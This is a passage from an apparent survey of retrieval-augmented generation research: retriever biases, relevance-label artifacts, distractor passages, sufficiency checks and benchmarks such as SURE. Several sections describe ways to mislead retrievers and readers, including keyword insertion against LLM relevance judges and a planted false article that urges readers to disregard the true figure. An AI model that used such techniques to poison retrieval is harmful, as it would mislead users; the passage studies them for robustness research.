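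This weakness depends on the model. GPT-4o did well on the random-word test in the same study. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, later used the same grading prompt and inserted queries or keywords at the start of unrelated and scrambled passages, up to three times each. GPT-4o gave a grade of 2 or 3 to at most 1% of these passages, and the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B did so for at most 2.9%. However, Tamber and Lin found that retrievers, rerankers and language-model judges were all vulnerable to some other kinds of inserted text.

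Search systems often retrieve irrelevant passages because they share words with the query, so a judge that overvalues those words is a particular problem for training data. Rahmani and colleagues compared 42 sets of machine-made labels and found that many ranked competing search systems in nearly the same order as human labels did, while some gave consistently higher grades than others. Labels can therefore be good enough to compare search systems and still mark many irrelevant passages as positive examples. If the same model both ranks and labels passages, it also risks labeling its own ranking mistakes as correct.

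### What else goes with a relevant label

Human labels are also associated with features other than the answer. Karlgren's 1996 paper *Stylistic Variation in an Information Retrieval Experiment* compared 74,516 *Wall Street Journal* articles by simple measures of style. TREC assessors had found 1,116 of them relevant to at least one of fifty queries and had read another 12,482 without finding them relevant to any. They had not read the rest, because no system had ranked them highly.

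| | Relevant | Read, not relevant | Not read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per article | 755 | 675 | 396 |
| Average words per sentence | 19.8 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| Average depth of sentence structure | 10.0 | 9.88 | 9.56 |

The differences between relevant and irrelevant articles were statistically significant, but small for everything except length. The gap was larger between articles the assessors had read and those they had not, so the search systems had already selected for style before the assessors saw any text. When Karlgren grouped the articles into ten rough types, the share that was relevant ranged from 0.3%, for a type consisting of very short items, to 2.9%.

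Some of this pattern arises because a long article covers more subjects and is therefore more likely to touch on the one in the query. Karlgren also expected assessors to favour documents that are easy to judge, but the study did not edit any documents, so it cannot separate such a preference from a link between style and topic. The pattern varied even within one newspaper. In the article type with the most relevant articles, the relevant ones had longer sentences than the irrelevant ones, but in another large type they had shorter sentences. Karlgren warned against treating the differences as general results. Like the headings, they could improve a ranker's results on one collection and worsen them on another.

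A document can also be relevant without being much use to the person searching. Dewan, Liu and Shah used records of fifty people working through nine search tasks. The participants rated the usefulness of each document they clicked, from 0 to 3, and outside assessors rated its relevance. Someone who has already read Passage A gains nothing from Passage C, which is just as relevant. A page about the ferry's last day may score low for relevance to the bridge and still help someone find the date.

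The researchers then asked six language models to predict the usefulness ratings from the relevance ratings and the participants' satisfaction, clicks and reading times. The best rank correlation with the participants' own ratings was 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Correlations were between −0.13 and 0.19 where relevance and usefulness disagreed, and no higher than 0.16 where they agreed. These figures are low partly because splitting the documents into groups of high and low usefulness leaves only two possible ratings in each group, so there is little order left to predict.

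Some of the gap depends on who does the judging. Dewan, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation*, report that on another dataset, outside annotators' direct ratings of usefulness correlated at only 0.35 with the searchers' own ratings. Neither paper counts how often a relevant document is useless or a useful one irrelevant, so the size of the divergence remains unclear. Usefulness also differs from containing the answer, because it depends on what the searcher already knows.

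### What contrastive training teaches

Contrastive training turns these labels into a retriever. For each question in the training data, it goes through these steps:

1. Take the passage marked relevant, called the positive, and one or more other passages, called negatives.
2. Score each passage against the question, using the dot product of their vectors.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
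4. Adjust the encoders slightly so that the positive's probability rises and the negatives' probabilities fall.

Karpukhin and colleagues minimise the loss

L = −log [ exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)) ]

where s₊ is the positive's score and sⱼ is the score of negative j. The fraction in brackets is the positive's probability. Nothing in this formula refers to an answer. The loss falls whenever the positive's score rises relative to the others, whatever feature brings that about.

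A toy retriever makes this easier to see. Suppose that it scores a passage by adding up three features, each multiplied by a weight: the number of times the passage names the Tarn Bridge, whether it gives an opening date (1 or 0), and whether it is in ordinary prose (1 or 0). For a retriever like this, one training step changes each weight in proportion to

(the feature's value in the positive) − (its average over all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities)

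All the weights start at zero, so with one negative, each passage has a probability of 0.5. Passage A is the positive. The table shows the weights after one step of size 1 for each choice of negative.

| Negative | Weight on the name | Weight on the date | Weight on prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage about cheese, in prose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Passage B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Passage C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

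When the cheese passage is the negative, the bridge's name and the date distinguish the two passages equally well, so training raises their weights equally, and more training on the same pair will never make the weights differ. Passage A then scores 1.0, while a passage that names the bridge three times but gives no date scores 1.5 and ranks higher.

Passages A and B each name the bridge once, so the name doesn't help tell them apart and only the date gains weight. This is why hard negatives are useful. They can also do harm, because a training program may pick passage C as a negative if nobody has marked it as relevant, even though it answers the question. A and C differ only in format, so the toy retriever then learns to prefer prose and learns nothing about dates.

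Real encoders have millions of weights and no predefined features, so what they learn is harder to predict. But their training signal still comes only from differences between positives and negatives. Karpukhin and colleagues mostly used the positives of other questions as negatives. These passages are usually about other topics, so an encoder can reject them by matching the topic alone. They also used hard negatives from BM25, which selects passages that share words with the question, so word overlap is less useful for rejecting those.

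Contriever, a retriever from Meta, is trained without relevance labels. Its training pairs are segments of the same document, with segments of other documents as negatives (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, 2025). Two segments of one article share a topic, but neither has to answer anything. When Fayyaz and colleagues compared documents with and without the answer, Contriever on average scored the ones without it higher. A version trained further on MS MARCO's relevance labels ranked 71% of the right passages for Natural Questions in its top ten, compared with 41% for the original. Relevance labels thus appear to teach a retriever something about answers that it does not learn from shared topics alone.

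### What trained retrievers prefer

To find out what else retrievers respond to, Fayyaz and colleagues needed documents in which they could move or remove a single fact. They used a dataset of Wikipedia articles in which people had marked facts as triples, such as *Albert Einstein – educated at – University of Zurich*. They used a template to turn each fact into a question, such as "Where was Albert Einstein educated?" They kept only questions for which one sentence of the article, the evidence sentence, contained both the subject and the answer. For each test they built 250 pairs of documents.

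| Test | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Opens with the evidence sentence | Opens with another sentence that names the subject but lacks the answer |
| Position | Evidence sentence at the start | Evidence sentence at the end |
| Literal match | Same form of the name as in the question | Another form, such as "New York City" for "NYC" |
| Brevity | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence followed by other sentences from the article |
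| Repetition | Evidence sentence plus two that name the subject | Evidence sentence plus two that do not |

Only the answer test removes the answer. In the other tests, both documents contain it, so a retriever that responded only to the answer's presence would score them about equally.

For each pair, the researchers subtracted the second document's score from the first's. They then applied a paired t-test to the 250 differences:

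t = (average difference) / (σ / √n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the differences and n is 250. If there were no real preference, a value beyond ±1.97 would occur less than 5% of the time.

All six retrievers in the main tests favored early position, literal match, brevity and repetition, though repetition had a weaker effect than the other three. In many cases these cues had a stronger effect than the answer. When the question used a short form of a name, documents with the same short form beat those with the long form, with t = 14.4 for the MS MARCO version of Contriever and 16.6 for Dragon+, one of the two strongest retrievers in the study.

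A large t shows that a preference is consistent, but not how much harm it does. Dividing t by √250 gives a rough measure of the preference's size, so a t of 14.4 means that the average gap was about 0.9 standard deviations. Removing most of an article is also a bigger change than replacing a name, so comparisons between tests are approximate. A preference for the short version is harmless when both versions contain the answer, and can even help a reader by giving it less text to process.

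Labels are not the only source of these preferences. In Karlgren's data the relevant articles were longer, yet these retrievers prefer short documents. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the cause is the need to fit a whole document into one vector. Contriever, for example, averages the vectors of all the words. Suppose, as a simplification, that each sentence has its own vector and that all the sentences count equally. If the evidence sentence would score 0.8 alone and each of eight unrelated sentences 0.1, the whole document scores

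(0.8 + 8 × 0.1) / 9 ≈ 0.18

A single sentence that names the subject without answering the question might score 0.6 and win easily.

Training seems to strengthen retrievers' preference for early text. Fayyaz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Coelho and colleagues, which found that this preference appears during contrastive pretraining, before any relevance labels are used, and grows with training on MS MARCO. The results from Fayyaz and colleagues partly fit this finding, since the MS MARCO version of Contriever was one of the two retrievers with the strongest position effect.

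The hardest test combined several cues. One document, the foil, repeated the subject's name twice and added a sentence that mentioned the subject but lacked the answer. The other contained the evidence sentence, with four unrelated sentences before it and the same four after it. For a question about the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil repeated the title and said the game had received mixed reviews. The other document named the publisher, Ubisoft, between sentences about a town in Nigeria.

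The six main retrievers scored the document with the evidence above the foil in 0.4% to 2.4% of the 250 pairs. Two models that need more compute did slightly better. ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for every word, reached 7.6%, and ReasonIR-8B, a much larger retriever, reached 8.0%.

The test shows that naming the subject, briefly and early, can easily outweigh containing the answer. Passages like B are common in real collections. But the result doesn't mean that real searches miss the answer nine times out of ten, because the researchers built the pairs to exploit known weaknesses. Few real passages put a fact about a video game in text about a Nigerian town. On Natural Questions, the same six retrievers put between 41% and 75% of the right passages in their top ten.

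Fayyaz and colleagues tested how different documents affected two reader models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With the evidence document, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o mini answered 88.0%. With the foil, accuracy fell slightly below the level without any document, partly because the models sometimes replied that the document did not contain the information. The researchers then added a false version of the evidence sentence to the foil, much like Passage D. Five of the six retrievers ranked this document above the true evidence in every pair, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of them. The readers did worse with this document than with none, with a drop in performance of up to 34%.

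### A preference for machine-written text

Dai and colleagues reported in 2024 that neural retrievers often rank passages written by a language model above human-written passages with nearly the same meaning. They added machine-written versions of passages to existing search collections, intending each version to preserve the original's meaning. If the rewriting succeeds, both versions support the same answers, so a consistent preference for one must come from something else in the text.

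*Perplexity Trap* (2025) proposes that the cause is perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. If a language model gives the words of a text probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ )

The more predictable a text's words are, the lower its perplexity. If every word has a probability of 1/4, for example, the perplexity is 4. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity. According to the paper, retrievers had already learned from human writing to favour predictable text, but few people noticed until collections began to include machine-written passages.

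The paper supports this with a two-stage regression, which estimates the effect of perplexity using only the variation in perplexity that a third variable predicts. Lower perplexity raised the relevance score across a range of retrievers and subject areas. The method assumes that the third variable affects the score only through perplexity. That assumption is doubtful if the variable is tied to whether a machine wrote the text, because machine-written text may also be better organised or closer to the wording of typical queries.

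*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) disputes the explanation that retrievers prefer machine-written passages because they have lower perplexity. Earlier work had measured perplexity with BERT, a general language model, and compared averages over whole collections. Machine-written passages can have both lower perplexity and higher relevance scores on average without the two going together in individual pairs. The 2026 paper therefore measured perplexity with the retriever's own network and checked how often, in pairs of human and machine versions, the version with the higher relevance score also had the lower perplexity. If perplexity explained the preference, the rate would be much higher than the 50% expected by chance, but the results did not support this. The paper attributes the preference to supervised fine-tuning, in which a retriever trains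 on relevance labels.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) tests that idea on 13 retrievers and 14 of the paired datasets. It compares retrievers trained on relevance labels with general-purpose models and with unsupervised retrievers. It also trains several unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO and measures their preference for LLM-generated text before and after. The before-and-after comparison is more informative, because different retrievers differ in many ways besides their training data. The paper concludes that training on relevance labels can produce the preference.

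MS MARCO dates from 2016, before language models could write passages of this kind, so its annotators can't have been rewarding machine authorship. The passages they marked relevant probably share some trait with machine-written text that the negatives have less of. If that trait isn't perplexity, nobody has identified it yet.

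## What do models do when a passage looks relevant but lacks the right answer?

Retrievers often rank a short passage that names the subject above a longer one that contains the answer. Researchers test the effect of such passages by giving models text like Passage B, which is on topic but has no opening date, or Passage D, which gives a false one.

### Measuring how much a passage distracts

Amiraz and colleagues score a distractor by how likely a model is to answer when it should abstain. Their prompt contains one question and one passage, and tells the model to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. For a question q and an irrelevant passage p, the distracting effect is

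DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.3 after Passage B, the distracting effect of B is 0.7. The score doesn't record what the model would have answered, so if a model has the date in its weights, ignores the instruction and answers 1931, that counts as distraction too. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this would affect all passages for a question similarly, so the score can still rank them.

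They collected distractors in three ways. The first was to take the highest-ranked irrelevant passages from an ordinary retriever, with or without a reranker. They discarded any passage that contained the correct answer or, according to a language inference model, implied it.

The second, answer-skewed retrieval, looks for text that is close to the question but far from its answer. It replaces the question's vector with

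E_Q(q) − λE_P(a)

where a is the correct answer and λ sets how strongly to avoid it. In the earlier two-number example, the question was (0.9, 0.2), and Passage B outscored Passage A by 0.83 to 0.78. Suppose the vector for "1931" is (0.1, 0.6) and λ is 1. The question's vector becomes (0.8, −0.4), and B now wins by 0.68 to 0.52.

The third was to have a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write four kinds of distractor, shown here with invented examples about the bridge.

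| Kind | What the passage contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | The topic without the answer | Passage B |
| Hypothetical | A different answer in an imagined situation | "With an earlier grant, the Tarn Bridge would have opened in 1925." |
| Negation | A wrong answer, which the passage denies | "It is a myth that the Tarn Bridge opened in 1940." |
| Modal | A wrong answer, stated as uncertain | "The Tarn Bridge may have opened in 1928." |

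Of the four kinds, modal passages were the most distracting on average and related-topic passages the least. One test question asked which movie has the song "On the Road Again" (the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*). A generated passage described it as a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, gave that film as its answer even though the prompt also contained the relevant passage. When the distractor instead named films with other songs by the same singer, the model answered correctly. Both distractors were on topic and named films, but only the first linked a wrong film to the song in the question.

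Wrong answers of this kind can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary retrieved passages, which nobody wrote to mislead, were among the most distracting. Some may contain facts that resemble the right answer, such as the opening date of the Tarn Bridge Hotel.

Amiraz and colleagues tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The models largely agreed on which passages were more distracting, but not on how distracting they were. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage had a distraction score of 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

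To measure the harm, they put a distractor in the prompt beside a passage that answered the question. They called a distractor hard if it scored above 0.8 and weak if it scored below 0.2. These are four of the seven models' accuracies on Natural Questions, in percent:

| Model | Right passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
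| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |

A hard distractor lowered the scores of all seven models, by 5.9 to 11.5 points, while a weak one lowered them by 0.5 to 5.4. Hard distractors affected the largest model least, but its score still fell by 5.9 points even though the prompt contained the answer.

Better retrieval makes this problem worse, as the earlier result on reranking showed. For every retrieval method in the study, irrelevant passages ranked near the top were also more distracting than those further down. A strong retriever's mistakes tend to be near misses, which are harder for the language model to reject than the plainly off-topic passages a weak retriever often returns. A strong retriever also finds the right passage more often, so this isn't a reason to use a weaker one.

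### Are random passages harmless?

*The Power of Noise* (2024) reported that plainly irrelevant text did no harm. When the researchers added random documents from the collection to a prompt that contained the right document, accuracy didn't fall, contrary to their expectations, and in some set-ups the answers even seemed to improve.

*The Powerless Noise* (2026) reproduced these results, then repeated the experiments with different prompts, newer kinds of model and different output limits. Accuracy rose substantially for every mix of documents, and the apparent benefit of random documents disappeared. The paper concludes that the original gain came from an interaction between the prompt, the output limits and the scoring. For example, suppose a length limit cuts off a wordy reply before it reaches the correct answer, "1931". The test records an error, although the model had found the date.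 If random documents happened to make replies shorter, they would raise the score without improving the model's reading.

The later result removes the reason for adding noise on purpose, but it does not show that random passages are as harmful as distractors. Models seem to recognise random text easily. The instruction-trained Gemma model that Yeh and Li tested declined to answer far more often when given random documents than when given distractors. Random passages are therefore a useful control. If accuracy falls with a distractor but not with a random passage of the same length, the extra text alone is not the cause.

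### Does the retrieved text contain enough to answer?

A distractor may be harmless if another passage gives the answer, so Joren and colleagues judge all the retrieved text together. They call it sufficient if some plausible answer follows from it. A context that says only "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for determining which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

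This check does not require the correct answer, so a system can run it on a new question. Joren and colleagues automated it by giving a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions and one worked example. The model lists the smaller questions it would have to settle, answers them from the text, and labels the context as sufficient or insufficient. Its labels agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text agreed with them on only 80.9%, even though that method requires the correct answer.

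The human labels also show how models divide their responses. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
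| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

When the context was insufficient, all four models abstained at least half the time, but three answered wrongly in more than a third of cases. Only 52 questions had insufficient context, so GPT-4o's 15.4% error rate represents eight wrong answers.

These rates depend heavily on the questions. On larger datasets, GPT-4o answered 44.1% to 61.4% of questions correctly when the automatic rater had labeled the context insufficient. Joren and colleagues also report that models on those datasets tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, the reverse of the pattern in the table. They had deliberately made the 115 cases difficult, often by adding text that was closely related to the question but did not answer it.

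Memory explains many of the correct answers from insufficient text, but Joren and colleagues found several other reasons:

- A yes-or-no question gives a guess an even chance of being right, and "Which band has more members?" offers only two choices.
- The text may supply one part of the answer and the model's weights another. For a question about an actress's role in a sitcom, the context named the actresses in a film but not their sitcom roles.
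- The question may be ambiguous, and the model may guess the intended meaning.
- The automatic rater, or the model that marks the answers, may have made a mistake.

Retrieval can also make models less likely to abstain when the text is poor. Joren and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is the intended effect of supplying answers, but they suggest that having any text at all may make a model more confident.

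### Choosing which questions to answer

A system could abstain whenever the rater labels the context insufficient, but it would then lose all the correct answers that models give from insufficient text. Joren and colleagues instead combine the rater's label with the model's own confidence. They fit a logistic regression, a simple formula for estimating probabilities. Written for the probability P that an answer is right, it has the form

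log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁c + b₂s

Here c is the model's confidence, s is 1 for sufficient context and 0 for insufficient, and the weights b₀, b₁ and b₂ come from past answers. The system answers only when its score is above a chosen threshold. If it answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 56 of those right, its coverage is 70% and its selective accuracy is 80%. A higher threshold usually raises accuracy and lowers coverage, so a medical system might use a higher one than a creative writing tool.

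For open models, they measured confidence by sampling 20 answers and asking the model five times whether each was correct. This was too expensive for commercial models, so they asked those for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. The sufficiency label came from FLAMe, a smaller rater whose labels matched people's on 87.8% of the 115 cases. FLAMe splits long text into chunks and counts the whole text as sufficient if any one chunk is, so it can miss an answer whose parts are in different chunks.

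When the system answered only the questions it was surest of, adding the label improved selective accuracy by more than 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, whose questions often combine facts from several Wikipedia pages. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was over 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. The label gave Gemma no benefit on MuSiQue, a harder set that also combines facts. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and the fitted weight on the label was zero. The method can only choose among the model's answers, so it can't help much when most of them are wrong.

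### Why does a model answer when the date is missing?

Suppose a reader gets Passage B and replies that the bridge opened in 1978. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Topical likeness: the passage is about the right bridge, so the model treats the year in it as the answer.
- Poor reading: the model confuses the closure to lorries with the opening.
- Reluctance to abstain: the model finds no opening date but guesses anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded answers more than admissions of ignorance.

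The distracting effect measures only the failure to abstain, so it cannot separate these explanations. When Amiraz and colleagues put a hard distractor beside the right passage, accuracy fell even though the model had no need to abstain, and reluctance to abstain cannot easily explain that loss. A general reluctance also cannot explain why the Gemma model abstained so readily on random documents. Gemma 2 27B gave wrong answers to a quarter of the questions with sufficient context, which suggests that poor reading also plays a part.

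Small changes to the Passage B example could test the explanations more directly. If the passage named another bridge and the model still answered 1978, the error would not depend on the passage naming the Tarn Bridge. Asking "What happened in 1978?" would show whether the model can read the sentence correctly. Offering a clear reward for abstaining might reduce guesses, but the model could also start refusing questions that the text answers.

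### One false article at the top of the results

A passage like D raises a different problem. A model that answers 1954 has read the passage correctly but is wrong to trust it, at least when better sources are available. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested this with models that run their own searches and choose which results to read.

They used GPT-5 to generate four invented worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. To exclude questions that a model could answer from its weights, they removed any that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions. Each model attempted each question ten times under normal conditions and ten times with one false article at the top of the first search's results. The true articles were still available, and the model had up to 100 rounds of searching and reading.

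One question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles give it as $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites a made-up study and says the true figure is widely misreported.

| | Correct without the false article | Correct with the false article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
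| People | 98% | 93% |

Two smaller models were almost always wrong even without the false article, so their results can't be used to measure its effect. The human test used only fifty questions from one world, so the drop from 98% to 93% amounts to two or three answers. The test is good evidence that people can solve the questions, but it measures only roughly how easily the false article misleads them. Both the people and the models were warned that some sources might be unreliable.

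The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the false article's rank. The article is first in the list, but it is also written for the topic of the question, gives a precise answer and tells the reader to disregard the true one. A researcher would have to move the same article to fifth or tenth place to measure the effect of rank, and keep it at the top but make it less persuasive to measure the effect of wording. Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position and present over-reliance on rank as a hypothesis.

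The records of the models' searches provide some evidence about cross-checking. GPT-5 made an average of 6.45 calls to its search and reading tools without the false article and 6.61 with it, so the conflict led to almost no extra checking. On the question about the penalty, GPT-4o read the false article and stopped. In some attempts GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure of $8.7 million. It weighed the evidence badly even after finding it, so requiring a model to read more sources might not be enough.

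The accuracy figures also don't show how many wrong answers repeated the false claim. GPT-5 answered incorrectly about a third of the time without the false article, so some of its errors in the second test may have had other causes.

### Changing relevance, facts and credibility one at a time

In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) separate some of these cues. They replace the search engine with a language model that writes one short document for each search, so rank has no effect. They set separate probabilities that each document is relevant, is factually correct and looks trustworthy, and lower one of these while keeping the other two at 100%.

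An irrelevant document here contains accurate text about a different question. A false document is on topic but has severe errors. An untrustworthy document gives correct facts in the style of a clickbait site, with a web address from a list of misleading websites. For example, one such page about the composer Debussy begins "OMG you won't believe".

They tested twelve systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, whose answers are short but hard to find. The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers for five of the systems. In the remaining cases, the system abstained, used up its 100 searches, or did not answer in the required format. "Medium" and "high" are settings for how much a model reasons before answering.

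| System | All documents good | All irrelevant | All false | All untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (medium) | 81.0 / 12.0 | 31.2 / 23.2 | 30.5 / 32.8 | 68.0 / 11.5 |
| GPT-5-mini (high) | 63.2 / 3.8 | 24.0 / 5.2 | 24.2 / 8.2 | 33.0 / 4.0 |
| Search-R1 | 80.2 / 19.5 | 14.5 / 79.2 | 10.5 / 89.5 | 79.0 / 21.0 |
| SpiqaDR | 61.0 / 30.5 | 4.5 / 52.2 | 4.8 / 79.8 | 63.7 / 29.8 |
| DR-Tulu | 59.8 / 28.4 | 11.6 / 33.8 | 11.1 / 59.1 | 40.9 / 20.5 |

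Search-R1, SpiqaDR and DR-Tulu are open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained to search. All five systems gave more wrong answers when the documents were relevant but false than when they were irrelevant, although neither kind contained the right answer. Rousseau and colleagues infer that irrelevant documents are easier to reject.

This difference could come from the topic or from the false documents stating an answer. Documents that are on topic but don't state an answer, like Passage B, would help separate the two explanations, but the experiment has no condition devoted to them.

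Search-R1 also answered wrongly 79.2% of the time when every document was off topic. Topical similarity can't explain those errors, which look more like a failure to abstain. GPT-5-mini at its high setting rarely gave a wrong answer in any condition, but it often kept searching until it reached the limit, even in 32% of its runs with good documents.

Many of the correct answers models gave when the retrieved documents were bad came from their weights. When every document was false, GPT-5-mini (medium) still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, while all twelve systems averaged 0.33% on BrowseComp-Plus. With no search at all, GPT-5-mini (medium) correctly answered 66% of the HotpotQA questions and 2% of the BrowseComp-Plus ones.

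Human checkers rejected 13 of 69 judgments that a document was factually correct, so some errors in the "all good" column may come from mislabeled documents. GPT-5 and its smaller versions date from 2025, and later models may do better on these tests.

The results for untrustworthy documents are harder to judge, because the facts in them are correct. Search-R1 hardly changed, which is ideal if the reader should use the supplied facts whatever their style, and worrying if it should assess its sources. Rousseau and colleagues take the second view. Their reliability-aware score gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong or malformed one, and 1 − ρ for abstaining or running out of searches, where

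ρ = (share trustworthy) × (share relevant) × (share factually correct)

An abstention earns half a point when half the documents look untrustworthy and the other conditions are perfect (ρ = 0.5), and as much as a correct answer when all the documents look untrustworthy. Averaged over the three worst conditions, GPT-5-mini (high) scored 0.96 with 27% of its answers correct, while Search-R1 scored 0.37 with 35% correct.

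## Which features change the answer when the facts stay the same?

Yang and colleagues built a test called SURE to measure how often real models change their answers after edits that leave the facts unchanged, like the one that turns Passage A into Passage C.

Yang and colleagues first looked for correlations. For each question, they collected retrieved passages that contained the correct answer and ranked them by the probability the model gave that answer after reading each one. For Mistral-7B, the highest- and lowest-ranked passages differed in length, readability, perplexity, variety of vocabulary and sentence structure. But the highest-ranked passages may also have stated the answer plainly rather than mentioning it in passing. To separate the two explanations, they edited passages directly.

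### How SURE edits a passage

They took 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, half of which Mistral-7B could answer without any retrieved text, and retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages for each. They then made fifteen kinds of edit.

| Type | Edits |
|---|---|
| Style | Simpler words and shorter sentences; longer sentences in a formal tone |
| Source | A paraphrase by a large language model; a paraphrase by the model under test |
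| Sentence order | Random; reversed; an order that a language model chooses |
| Format | JSON; HTML; YAML; Markdown |
| Metadata | A date before or after the end of the model's training data; a Wikipedia or Twitter address |

SURE's format edits alter a passage less than the change from A to C does. Passage C splits the facts into labeled fields, but SURE's JSON version has only two fields, one for the title and one for the whole passage in its original prose. The HTML version puts a few tags around the same text.

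The two checks described earlier test whether an edit kept the facts the same. In the first, a language model judges whether the original and edited versions follow from each other. The second rejects a passage if the edit removed or added the exact words of the correct answer. About 79% of the style edits passed both checks, as did 84% of the paraphrases, 91% of the reorderings and almost 99% of the format and metadata edits.

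Some changes of meaning could still pass both checks. Suppose a rewrite turns "It opened in 1931" into "By 1931 it was open", which allows for an earlier date. The second check passes because the string "1931" is still there. The first check should fail, but it prompts the model to answer "entailment" if the two passages are paraphrases, and a model that compares their overall meaning could easily overlook the word "by". The risk is greatest for style edits and paraphrases, which replace the most words. Format edits don't change the sentences, so a changed answer after one is better evidence of reliance on a spurious feature.

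Yang and colleagues then run the model on both versions and count a reply as right if it contains an accepted answer. They report three rates:

- The lose rate is the share of pairs that go from right to wrong after the edit.
- The win rate is the share that go from wrong to right.
- The robustness rate is the share that stay right or stay wrong.

The three add up to 100%, and they give the change in accuracy:

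accuracy after = accuracy before − lose rate + win rate

### Results for questions the model already knew

The table shows some of Mistral-7B's results, in percent, for passages that contain the answer to a question the model could also answer from its weights.

| Edit | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Unchanged | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler style | 7.33 | 7.67 | 85.00 | 73.02 | 73.37 |
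| Paraphrase by a large model | 5.91 | 6.47 | 87.62 | 71.81 | 72.36 |
| Reversed sentences | 5.44 | 5.22 | 89.34 | 69.91 | 69.69 |
| JSON | 7.96 | 3.51 | 88.53 | 70.81 | 66.35 |
| HTML | 9.30 | 3.67 | 87.03 | 70.81 | 65.18 |
| Markdown | 3.98 | 3.53 | 92.49 | 70.81 | 70.36 |
| Later date | 2.74 | 2.40 | 94.87 | 65.04 | 64.70 |
| Twitter address | 2.68 | 3.73 | 93.59 | 65.04 | 66.08 |

Simplifying the style left accuracy at about 73%, although 15% of the answers changed between right and wrong. HTML lowered accuracy more because it turned 9.30% of all answers from right to wrong, or about 13% of those that had been right, and corrected only 3.67%.

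The effect of a format also depends on the model, so no single format would be safest for every model. HTML lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 63.91% to 55.75%, a larger drop than Mistral's, but Markdown raised Llama's accuracy to 67.04%.

Mistral's outcomes were only slightly more stable on questions it could answer without retrieved text. Simplifying the style left 85.00% of outcomes unchanged on those questions and 82.95% on the rest, where accuracy before the simplification was much lower, at 56.31%.

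A high robustness rate can also mean that a model is always wrong. When Mistral couldn't answer a question on its own and the passage lacked the answer, the rate was above 98% for every edit. Almost every reply was wrong both before and after the edit, and SURE counts two different wrong answers as no change.

These rates include some chance variation. Yang and colleagues used a setting that lets a model's answers vary slightly from run to run, and they did not report how often the outcome changed when the same prompt was run twice. Adding a date changed about 5% of outcomes, and much of that could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the 15% that changed with a simpler style.

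The baseline accuracy for the metadata results is lower, at 65.04%, nearly the same as Mistral's accuracy after the plain HTML edit. The metadata edits also use HTML, so the baseline is probably an HTML page without the date or address. If so, the small changes come from the metadata alone. Mistral was no less accurate with a Twitter address than with a Wikipedia one, though many people would trust the Twitter address less.

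### Why the harder subset gives no base rate

The full set is large, so Yang and colleagues made a smaller one, SIG_Wiki, to compare more models. For each edit, they randomly drew 100 pairs from those on which both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were inconsistent. Even GPT-4o, a much stronger model, switched between right and wrong answers on 11% of the pairs with a Twitter address.

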